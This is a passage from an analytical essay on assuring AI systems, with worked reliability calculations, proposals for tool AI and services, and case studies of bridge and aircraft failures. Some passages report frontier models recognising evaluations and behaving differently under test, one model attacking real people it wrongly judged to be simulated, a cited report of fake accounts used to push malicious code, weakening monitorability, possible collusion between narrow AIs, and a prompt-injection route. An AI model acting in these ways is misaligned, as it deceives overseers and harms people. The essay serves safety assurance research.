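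Developers do use evidence from earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with the company's previous models, that its newer ones are unlikely to have severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against what the developers intended. The report also uses other arguments, and it lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. This is a reasonable way to use such evidence, but it is much weaker evidence than an engine company gets from its previous engine.

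Evidence of failure carries over to the next model more easily than evidence of safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low because of the recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. A clean record is a weak reason to stop looking for a behavior, but a failure is a good reason to look for it in the next model because it shows that a training process can produce it.

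### Assuring the learned part, or guarding it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways to make a system safe when it contains machine learning. From the *trustworthiness perspective*, people seek assurance for the learned component itself, through careful training, testing and internal restrictions. From the *dependability perspective*, they trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that limit what it can do. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both, and a spectrum between them, but work near the dependability end.

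Their reason is that *fault avoidance*, or keeping faults out of a component, is currently infeasible for machine learning. To assure a conventional component, engineers show that certain properties hold in all circumstances, which requires a detailed understanding of how it works. Nobody has that understanding of most learned components, and testing cannot replace it, for the reasons above. Proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" would supply mathematical guarantees, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider them speculative. They mention progress in matching learned concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but say it is still some way short of what assurance requires. Later interpretability research also falls short for frontier models.

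The alternative is *fault tolerance*, which means catching an error before it causes harm. Take a drone with a learned autopilot that must stay inside a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it strays. Suppose testers fly the drone for 3,000 hours and the autopilot never tries to leave. By the $3/n$ rule, it tries at most once in 1,000 hours. Suppose engineers can also show that the guard fails at most once in a million attempts. Then the rate at which the drone escapes is at most

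$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} \text{ per hour}$$

With these illustrative numbers, the drone now meets the one-in-a-billion requirement after 3,000 hours of flight testing instead of 3 billion. The guard is a normal design, so engineers can rely on their understanding of it, and the autopilot can stay as radical as they like.

The multiplication is valid only if the guard is no more likely to fail when the autopilot does. If both rely on the same satellite signal, one jammer could defeat them together. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. The result also covers only the hazard the guard checks, so a drone that stays inside its airspace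 can still hit another drone there.

Guarding is much harder when it depends on perception. A guard for a self-driving car needs the locations of pedestrians, and the software that finds them normally uses machine learning too. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Uber test car that killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the car classified her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and "unknown", sometimes switching back and forth, so it never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfect check on the car's planned movements would not have helped if it had relied on the same perception software.

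A simple radar with an emergency brake does not need machine learning, so engineers can assure it. But it acts late and abruptly, and braking isn't the right response to every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a second learned system, developed separately, that would watch for danger and act early so that the brake is seldom needed. Nuclear plants similarly have a shutdown system behind two gentler ones. For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby would also use different simple guards for different conditions, such as slow traffic and open highway. They claim only weak assurance for the learned layers, which are mainly meant to keep interventions by the simple guards rare enough to tolerate.

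General-purpose models are harder still, because a guard needs a rule it can check. Ordinary software can stop an email agent from writing to anyone outside the company, but it can't check whether a message to a colleague is misleading. The developer also can't list everything that might go wrong, because it doesn't know all the jobs people will give the model. In their companion paper, Bloomfield and Rushby break classical assurance into eight steps, from describing the system's surroundings to making the overall case for safety. Learned components make it difficult to specify how the system works and to verify that it works that way. With general-purpose models, earlier steps such as finding the hazards and setting the safety requirements are difficult too, and the work falls to whoever builds the application. For example, a company that adapts a model to give medical advice can decide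 that the model doesn't need to discuss chemical weapons and block the topic.

In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby complained that none of the company and government safety frameworks they examined mentioned guards of this kind. Developers mostly proposed to adjust the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". That criticism is now partly out of date. Anthropic's 2026 risk report, for example, describes sandboxes and systems that block actions in the company's internal use of its models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, says it is typical for one frontier agent to monitor another. Such a monitor is useful, but it is also a learned component, so by Bloomfield and Rushby's standard it needs its own guard. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that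 make such monitoring possible are weakening.

### Models that suspect a test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Engineers sometimes have reason to doubt this even with conventional products. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. But somebody had written that software, and researchers could find the responsible code.

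Frontier models learn to recognize tests without being programmed to. AISI reported in December 2026 that, in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs. A model that considers this possibility may not believe it or act on it, but suppose, as a worst case, that the model behaves perfectly whenever the thought occurs to it. Then only 40,000 of a million clean test tasks would be informative. The upper bound on the failure rate would rise from three in a million to 75 in a million, or from 30 failures a day to 750 in the earlier example.

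It is much less clear how much the suspicion changes behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a different measure, taken from Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2. Reviewers with access to the model's internal activity looked for cases in which it treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. A second stage of scoring found good evidence of this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changes as a result, or even in which direction. An auditor would need that estimate to correct the bound.

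Anthropic states that Mythos 5's awareness of evaluation was significant and "not always verbalized", so reading what a model writes is not enough to tell whether it knows it is being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because they were better trained or because they recognized the test. Either would produce the same test results, but only better training would make the models safer in use.

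Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an AISI test in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. When the researchers simulated the situation again, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that such people were part of the simulation. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation, rather than excusing it as something that only happens in tests. A model that can wrongly decide that real people are simulated could also do so outside a test.

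### Do AI systems only have to match people?

Almost nobody requires a human worker to fail less than once in a billion hours, so it may seem unfair to require that of AI. Littlewood and Strigini themselves gave the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons make mistakes often enough that a moderately dependable robot would reduce the risk in many cases.

Driving shows how much easier the task becomes. Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents in the United States at a little over 10 per billion miles. To show at 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse than 10, a company needs

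$$\frac{3}{10 / 1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 300 \text{ million miles}$$

without a fatal accident. A thousand cars averaging 30 miles an hour day and night would cover that in about 14 months. The same number of machines would need 340 years to meet the aircraft requirement.

The test is hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of completing 300 million miles without a fatal accident. A car ten times as safe would have about a 74% chance. The miles also have to be comparable to those people drive, since a car that drives only in good weather on familiar streets should do better than the national average. People may also want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a former head of Volkswagen who thought that even a tenfold reduction in Germany's road deaths would be nowhere near good enough if driverless cars caused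 the remaining deaths. The same thousand cars would have to drive for more than a century to show that they are a hundred times safer than human drivers.

The reply works best for everyday work where people can correct mistakes. If clerks get one invoice in 200 wrong, 600 clean invoices are enough to show that an agent does no worse, and a company can collect those in a day or two. But copies of one model may all make the same mistake on the same morning, whereas clerks make different ones, so a company that switches entirely to the model could have a lower error rate and a worse disaster.

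For deliberate harm, the human standard can be very demanding. A bank whose 10,000 employees each complete 20 tasks a day, 250 days a year, handles 50 million tasks a year. If one employee a year steals customer data, the human rate is one theft in 50 million tasks. To show by testing alone that an agent is no worse, the bank would need the agent to complete 150 million test tasks without a theft, and the agent would have to be unable to distinguish those tasks from real work.

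## Restricting AI to narrow tasks and tools

The bank could avoid most of that testing by giving the AI less to do. Software that only marks suspicious payments for a clerk to check, and cannot send data anywhere, has little opportunity to steal it. Several writers have argued that developers should build advanced AI more like this software and less like an employee. They disagree about what to restrict, and none of them presents the idea as a preference for normal design.

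### Google Maps as a model for AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for building AI as a tool in a May 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute. The institute hoped to build a superhuman AI with goals so well designed that people could safely let it act on them. In the part of the critique that LessWrong reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he asked why the AI had to act at all. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the driver the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

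He described agents and tools as differing in their instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximize some quantity P, given a set of data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool displays A along with its likely effects and some other actions that score well. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the last step can build either one.

Karnofsky expected building AI as a tool to improve safety in two ways. First, a person would decide whether to act on its recommendations. Second, nothing in its instructions would reward it for getting a recommendation accepted, so he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception, although a tool might still misread a question and rank a wrong answer first.

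He also answered some objections. If the AI needed more data, it could recommend what people should collect. If it was supposed to improve itself, engineers could stop the process after a set number of rounds and have a better tool. If people built agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals, he thought the remedy was security measures to stop them.

Karnofsky argued partly that practically all software already worked as a tool, which comes close to an argument for normal design. Frontier models have weakened that argument. Training produces a single network in which nobody can identify the quantity P or the step that calculates A. It also rewards answers that people rate highly, which can favor a persuasive answer over a correct one, so Karnofsky's reason for not expecting trickery no longer holds. His division still applies in the software around the model, where a developer can make the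 program that carries out an agent's commands show each one to a person first.

This protects people only if they can judge what they see. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, classed Karnofsky's proposed system as a "planning Oracle" in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. A driver can usually recognize a bad route, but a doctor who reads a 300-page plan for a new drug may miss a fatal mistake in it.

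### AI as a collection of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, put the restriction on the task. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that people could get the benefits of a superhuman general AI from a large collection of AI services, including services that develop new services. As LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines it, a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. (CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services.)

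Drexler's main example is translation. A translation service takes in a text and returns it in another language, which completes the task. It might translate better if it knew a lot about psychology, history and geophysics. Drexler had no objection to such broad knowledge, but he wanted to limit what the system does with it.

Narrow systems are supposed to be safer partly because their tasks are short. Theorists worry that an AI with a long-term goal would seek money, computers and its own survival, because these are useful for almost any such goal. A system that only has to finish a page has no use for them. Drexler also separated development from use. Learning happens during development, and customers get a stable product for a specific purpose, which engineers can test at length before release. Even rapid improvement in AI would then come from stable systems building other stable systems,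 without any system having to rewrite itself.

Drexler pointed out that much of this is ordinary software engineering. Programmers have long divided large systems into modules with fixed connections between them, so that they can understand the whole without knowing everything about each part. In Vincenti's terms (which Drexler did not use), the arrangement of services would be a normal design even if the networks inside them stayed radical. Drexler did not think this would remove the danger. The risks in his chapter "The AI-services model brings ample risks" include bad actors with better tools and people who use the services to build dangerous agents.

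### Tool AI as public policy

More recent advocates want governments to impose the restriction. In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark (2024), a physicist at MIT, defined tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them reach particular goals. He proposed allowing every AI tool that meets national safety standards, which would be stricter for riskier tools. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all mental tasks at least as well as people. Like an unapproved drug, AGI would be held back until its makers could show that they control it. The standards for the most dangerous products would be numerical. His examples are a failure rate below one in a million per hour for jet engines and a meltdown risk below one in a million per year for nuclear reactors.

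This definition includes control, so nobody can establish that a product is a tool without measuring how well people control it. Showing by testing alone that a system fails no more than once in a million hours would take about 3 million hours without a failure. Tegmark's proposal therefore relies on the same evidence that frontier developers struggle to supply, and its main effect is to decide who has to wait while that evidence is missing.

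*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) offers a definition that people can apply before measuring anything, based on three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, is extremely capable but narrow. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful but also more dangerous, so they need more careful management. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, would keep developers from combining all three at or above the level of top human experts.

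To enforce this, Aguirre would cap the computation that developers may use to train and run a model. He would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable for harm, even if they had been careful, and protect makers of more limited systems from that liability. His newer essay series, *A Better Path for AI*, still emphasizes purpose-built tools. *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a May 2026 podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, proposes measures including liability, limits on access and external guardrails. An announcement of the series, which the blog Donline (2026) reposted, describes market incentives that would favor controllable tools over autonomous agents.

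In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre writes that autonomous systems would need guarantees, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He hopes that reason can be a mathematical proof that the system has certain properties, such as a working off-switch. Such a proof needs an exact specification, which engineers can write for an off-switch but not for "does not mislead the user".

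Aguirre accepts that restricting AI this way would delay cures for diseases. His answer to whether people can manage powerful tools is "a clear...maybe".

### Narrow and normal are different things

All these proposals favor bounded systems, and it would be easy to take them as arguments for normal design. But narrow and normal are separate properties, as the turbojet and the personal computer showed, and AI systems can differ in the same way:

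| | Normal design | Radical design |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A pocket calculator | AlphaFold 2, when it appeared in 2020 |
| General | A personal computer | A frontier agent, because of its learned workings |

AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Although this task is very narrow, the design was radical because it replaced most of the usual steps with a network that predicts the positions of the atoms from the protein's sequence and those of related proteins.

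AlphaFold 2 was still easy to judge because its task was narrow. Organizers of a regular contest gave competitors the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published, then compared the predictions with the measurements. This showed that the network worked without anyone having to understand it. Designers still have to gather the experience that a normal design starts with, but a narrow task can let them do so much faster.

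### What a smaller job does for testing

In a hazard analysis, engineers list everything a system can do and ask what would happen if it did each thing wrongly, late, or not at all. If software scores mammograms for cancer risk, a score can be too low, too high, missing, or attached to the wrong patient. A team could work through those cases in an afternoon. An agent that can choose among 20 actions at each of 10 steps has about ten trillion possible sequences, so the team would have to guess which ones matter.

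A narrower operating domain also reduces the number of tests. Suppose a system's accuracy depends on six conditions, such as the make of the X-ray machine, and each condition can take three values. That gives $3^6 = 729$ combinations. By the $3/n$ rule, it takes 3,000 clean trials to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, so covering every combination takes

$$729 \times 3{,}000 \approx 2.2 \text{ million trials.}$$

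If the hospital uses one make of machine and can hold three other conditions constant, 9 combinations remain and 27,000 trials are enough. The hospital has to keep to those conditions afterward, because the trials don't cover others, such as a different make of machine.

However, a tool with a narrow output can still draw on a broad range of data. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it got credit for "predicting" sepsis that was already being treated. The mistake was hard to see because the tool used so many kinds of patient data.

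### Mammograms and hurricanes

A recent Swedish trial shows how much narrow systems can do. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is usual in Europe, or by radiologists working with AI. The software marked suspicious areas and sorted the images by risk, so that most needed only one reader. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in The Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could have been due to chance. In interim results, AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to a January 2026 report on the trial by ecancer.

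This is unusually good evidence because the researchers compared real patients' outcomes instead of relying on a test set. It supports radiologists using the software in a particular way, but it doesn't show that the software would do as well alone or that a different program would do as well.

The second result comes from hurricane forecasting. Conventional forecasts solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, whereas Google DeepMind's model learned from records of past weather. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared it with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Through September 6 of the 2026 season, the model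 predicted storms' paths better than those forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and their strength about as well.

The hurricane model began as a radical design, since nobody can fully explain how it predicts a storm's path from past weather. It is quickly building a track record because each forecast can be checked against the storm within days. Forecasters at the center use the model in much the way Karnofsky had in mind. They compare it with other models and issue the official forecast themselves, so they can overrule it on a strange storm.

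### Are specialized models still better?

General models have overtaken specialized ones in several fields. Google had trained a model called Med-PaLM 2 for medicine, and it scored 86.5% on a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Nori, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that GPT-4, with no special medical training, reached 90.2% when they prompted it carefully. Mathematics went the same way. In 2024 Google DeepMind used two specialized systems to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They reached the silver-medal standard, with people translating the problems into a formal language and up to three days of computing for some of them. A year later a version of the company's general Gemini model reached the gold standard in ordinary language, within the contest's four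 and a half hours. (It had some extra training on mathematics.)

Images were harder. In *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025), Datta and colleagues gave 50 difficult cases to radiologists, who got 83% right, and to GPT-5, which got 30%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 51% a couple of months later, and general models have improved a lot since then, so these figures show the trend but not the current gap.

Specialized models seem safest from competition with general models where the data look nothing like text, as with the state of the atmosphere, or where users need millions of cheap, fast answers. Even there, a general agent can use the specialized model as a tool. A chemist's agent, for example, can run AlphaFold instead of predicting a protein's shape itself. The narrow system then becomes part of a general one, and the agent decides what to do with the answer.

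### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will not stay with tools even if tools are safer. His first reason is economic. By Amdahl's law, the slowest step limits the whole process. If an AI drafts a letter in two minutes and a clerk takes ten to check it, making the drafting instant only cuts the total from twelve minutes to ten. The better the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the clerk.

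People may also stop adding anything to the tool's work. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, grandmasters first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they chose among the computer's suggestions. Gwern writes that by about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People also check a tool less when they trust it, so the safety that Karnofsky expected from having a human decide declines as they use the tool.

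Gwern's second reason is that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose what to look at, which experiment to run next and how long to think will learn more from the same amount of data than one that can't make these choices. For instance, a medical trial that shifts patients toward the more promising treatments as results come in can reach an answer with fewer patients than one that fixes at the start how many will get each treatment. He also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always refrain from acting, in which case it is a tool.

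The proof holds for the best possible agent, given Gwern's assumption that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, but a buyer has to choose among existing agents. An extra ability is harmless only if the system never uses it wrongly, and a hospital that cannot show this may be better off without the ability. Many of Gwern's examples, such as a transformer's attention mechanism, also happen inside the computer, so a developer can use all of these techniques during training and still sell a product that only displays a score.

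The economic argument is harder to answer, and the spread of coding agents since he made it in 2016 largely matches his prediction. The argument is weaker where human checking is not the slow step. A hurricane center issues its forecasts every six hours, so removing the forecaster would save little time. The argument also doesn't apply where each decision is important enough that people will accept a delay for human checking, as most patients would before an operation.

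Gwern also doubts that tools stay passive. When millions of drivers follow a navigation app, the app in practice directs traffic, though nobody authorized it to. Its routes change the traffic it was predicting and can send a line of trucks through a village.

### When services add up to an agent

Suppose a company uses two AI services with bounded tasks: one writes plans, and the other carries out whatever plan it receives. If the company connects them and adds a scheduler that starts them every morning with the previous day's results, it has an agent that pursues a goal indefinitely, even though it never bought one. Every component may be a normal design while the combination is radical. Testing the components separately also doesn't show how they will behave together. A company with 20 services can run three different ones in sequence in 6,840 ways, and its engineers will have tested only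 a few.

Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, think people might operate narrow agents safely if limited abilities make the risk of losing control small enough. But they also warn that separate narrow AIs could collude in ways their owners did not intend. They suggest limiting an agent's actions to its own field, such as driving a car, and having a separate AI without goals predict whether a proposed action would do harm.

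Drexler thinks collusion is fragile and that designers can disrupt it. They can use systems with different knowledge and roles, have some compete to propose solutions while others look for flaws, and give the critics no memory of earlier rounds, so that they cannot develop a habit of returning favors. These precautions are sensible, and a company can adopt most of them today. They work less well if all the services are copies of the same two or three frontier models, which may share blind spots even when given different instructions. Companies also have a commercial reason not to limit memory, because customers like assistants that remember them.

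### Keeping a general model to one task

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that the 2019 report neglected *foundation models*, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. It says the report gave the impression of an economy in which developers train a separate model from scratch for each task. Today the mammogram service, the translation service and the legal service may well be one model with three sets of instructions.

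Drexler largely accepted the point in his own review, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but language models showed that a single general technology could provide them all. He still thinks the services picture is fairly accurate, because developers adapt general models to focused roles, and the adapted versions are cheaper and more reliable. But he called the task focus of such models "flawed, but bounded", and noted that the same model can help with a chore or propose a plan for world conquest, depending on the prompt. He also thought general agents were easier to build than he had assumed, and that people would probably build them.

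How far a general model has really been narrowed depends on the method:

| Method | What it restricts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | What the model normally tries to do | Someone talks it out of them, or hides other instructions in a document it reads |
| Further training on one task | What it tends to do | Most of its other abilities remain |
| Distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one on one task) | What it is able to do | It may copy the large model's mistakes |
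| Limits on its data and tools | What it can see and affect | It can misuse whatever channels remain |

The last two methods come closest to what Drexler and Karnofsky wanted. A letter-writing model that can only return text to a doctor's screen cannot email a patient's records to a stranger, however cleverly someone words the request, but it can still put a wrong dose in the letter. Ordinary software enforces the limit on the model's tools, so engineers can assure that limit the same way as the drone's guard.

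### A hospital chooses a mammogram reader

A hospital that screens 20,000 women a year might have to choose between two companies' products. One is the specialized reader from the Swedish trial. The other is a general agent that reads the images, looks up earlier scans, writes the report and books the follow-up appointment. The agent would save much more staff time, and its developer says it reads images at least as well as the specialized reader.

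The hospital might plan to try the agent for a year and see. If 7 women in every thousand have cancer, that year will include 140 cancers. Suppose the agent catches 80.5% of them, the same share as in the Swedish trial. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.805 \times 0.195}{140}} \approx 0.066$$

or 6.6 percentage points. That is about the whole difference between screening with AI and without it in the trial. After a year, the hospital could barely tell whether the agent was as good as the specialized reader or no better than the old method. It would also have to wait longer to count the misses, since many show up only when a woman develops symptoms, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

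A cheaper way to compare how well the two systems read images is to run both on the hospital's archive. Ten years of images with known outcomes would contain about 1,400 cancers and reduce the margin to about 2 points. The archive can't show how radiologists would respond to either system's advice or whether the agent books the right patient for a biopsy.

If the specialized reader and the general model score about the same, the hospital should buy the specialized reader, because only that one has been tested in a trial. The hospital should still check that the trial's machines and patients resemble its own. It can use a general model to draft letters that a person then sends.

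If the general model catches 90% of cancers, the answer changes, because turning it down would mean missing about 13 more cancers a year. The hospital could then buy the model without the agent, insist on a fixed version, give it only the images, and accept only a score and marks for the radiologist to look at. The clerk could keep handling the booking until the agent has its own track record.

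## How established designs fail

A hospital that buys the proven mammogram reader trusts its record, but engineers have sometimes trusted a design's record too much. In 1846 a British government inspector approved an iron railway bridge over the River Dee, the longest of its type. He disliked the design, but he more or less admitted that he approved the bridge because so many others like it seemed successful. It collapsed the next year. Henry Petroski, a civil engineer who wrote about the history of failures, retold the story in American Scientist (2004).

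Normal design can fail when engineers stretch a familiar form until a factor they used to ignore becomes critical, as in the classic case of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. It can also fail when a seemingly small change introduces something new, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

By the 1930s suspension bridges were an established design. The roadway hangs from cables strung between towers, and a truss or girder along its edge keeps it from bending too much. Leon Moisseiff, a leading designer, had helped develop a theory showing that long bridges need less stiffening than engineers had thought, so designers made roadways narrower and shallower.

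At Tacoma Narrows, in Washington State, Moisseiff went further than anyone had before. Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, had drawn a stiffening truss 25 feet deep, but Moisseiff's design used a solid girder only 8 feet deep. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* reports that the span was 72 times as long as the roadway was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York. The New York bridge was about as shallow for its length, but its deck weighed 31,000 pounds per foot, compared with less than 6,000 at Tacoma, and the extra weight helped hold it steady.

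The Tacoma Narrows Bridge heaved up and down in the wind even during construction. On November 7, 1940, four months after it opened, the wind reached 42 miles an hour and the bridge began to twist. The roadway tilted 45 degrees one way and then the other, about 12 times a minute, until most of the main span fell into the water. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reports that federal investigators found the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered, including wind.

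A simplified model shows how a bridge can pass that check and still fall down. If the deck twists by an angle $\theta$, then

$$I\ddot{\theta} + (c - aU)\,\dot{\theta} + k\theta = 0$$

where $I$ is the deck's resistance to being turned, $c$ is the friction that damps its motion, $k$ is its stiffness and $U$ is the wind speed. The number $a$ measures how strongly the wind feeds a twist that has already begun, and it depends on the deck's shape. When $U$ is below $c/a$, a twist dies away. Above that speed, each twist is larger than the last.

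A static check assumes that the deck is still, so $\dot{\theta}$ is zero, and $a$ and $c$ drop out of the calculation. The designer could have doubled every safety margin in the static check without learning the speed at which twisting starts to grow. (Engineers still argue about exactly how the wind and the deck interacted at Tacoma.)

Earlier designers knew about this danger. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied bridges that wind had destroyed and added trusses and extra cables to resist it. These worked so well that later engineers forgot what they were for. *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by Washington State's transportation department, notes that the last major suspension bridge failure before Tacoma was in 1889. Four months after the Tacoma collapse, the engineering professor J. K. Finch published a list of the old wind failures and wrote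 that they "had simply been forgotten."

The United States now requires wind-tunnel tests for every bridge built with federal money, and the rule will still apply when designers no longer remember why it exists. This is a better reason for confidence that nobody will repeat Moisseiff's mistake than the one Jackson gives, which is that suspension bridge designers now teach it to their successors. The profession had learned much the same lesson before and lost it within about 50 years.

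### A major failure every 30 years?

In 1977, Paul Sibly and his thesis adviser, A. C. Walker, examined 143 structural accidents and found that the most prominent bridge failures had occurred about 30 years apart. The Dee bridge fell in 1847, the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and Tacoma Narrows in 1940. In 1970, two steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction, one in Wales and one in Australia.

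This looks too regular to be chance. Suppose we fix the first and last dates, which are 123 years apart, and scatter the other three at random between them. The probability that no gap is shorter than 28 years is

$$\left(1 - \frac{4 \times 28}{123}\right)^3 \approx 0.0007$$

or about one in 1,400. But there are some 464 million ways to choose five accidents from 143, so a list of that length would contain plenty of evenly spaced sets even if the dates were random. Sibly and Walker do not seem to have gone looking for one. Sibly first chose large metal bridges that had collapsed dramatically, and the pair pointed out the spacing later. Still, somebody had to decide which collapses were dramatic enough to count. Sibly and Walker themselves offered the interval as a point for discussion.

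A prediction is a better test of the pattern. The Geophysical Institute in Alaska reported that Petroski used it to forecast the catastrophic failure, around 2000, of a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables fixed to its towers. No such bridge failed then. Petroski then counted as failures two new footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which the authorities closed because they swayed so much, though neither fell down. Discover suggested that the predicted collapse came seven years late, when a highway bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, but Petroski excluded that bridge because undersized steel plates caused its collapse. A cable-stayed bridge did collapse in Genoa in 2018, after its stays had corroded.

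Many different outcomes would have counted as confirming the theory, so it was likely to look right by chance. If suitable failures happened at random once a decade on average, there would be a 63% chance of at least one between 1995 and 2005. The 30-year interval is therefore weak evidence about when the next failure will happen.

Sibly and Walker's explanation of *why* the bridges failed is much better supported, because it is based on the technical investigation of each collapse. In early, smaller examples of each form, some factor had little effect on strength or stability. That factor became decisive as engineers built larger bridges, and by then they had forgotten the limits of their method. The footbridges fit this account, although they didn't collapse. People push slightly sideways as they walk, which hardly matters on a short, stiff bridge. On a long, slender one, the deck begins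 to sway, and people adjust their steps to keep their balance, which makes it sway more. The Paris bridge swayed on opening day even though engineers had tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat.

Even so, these cases don't show how often established designs fail, because nobody counted the many bridges for which engineers stretched such a design successfully.

### A minor change to the Boeing 737

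In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus. Believing it had no time to design an airplane from scratch, Boeing put larger engines on the 737. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the result as the 12th derivative of an airplane first certified in 1967.

The 737 sits low to the ground, so engineers had to mount the new engines higher and further forward. This changed how the airplane handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The nose tended to rise further, and in one required test maneuver the pilot felt the control column slacken. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

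MCAS read the angle of attack from one sensor at a time. On October 29, 2018, a false reading led it to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight repeatedly until the airplane crashed, killing 189 people. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019, killing 157 more people. In its review, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands first among the safety issues.

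Regulators from nine countries and the European Union examined how the airplane had won approval, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) contains their findings. Several assumptions had let the change through:

| Assumption | Problem |
|---|---|
| MCAS was not new, because a military tanker already had it | The 737 version differed in important ways in what it did and how |
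| The sensor needed no fresh review, because nobody had changed it | A false reading could now move the tail |
| Pilots would respond correctly within four seconds | The reviewers found no studies to support the official guidance behind this figure |
| Several false activations were no worse than one | This was true only if pilots fully corrected each one before the next |
| High-speed flight was the critical case | Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds during flight tests and did not update the safety assessment |
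| MAX pilots would have flown the previous 737 | The Ethiopian first officer had gone straight to the MAX |

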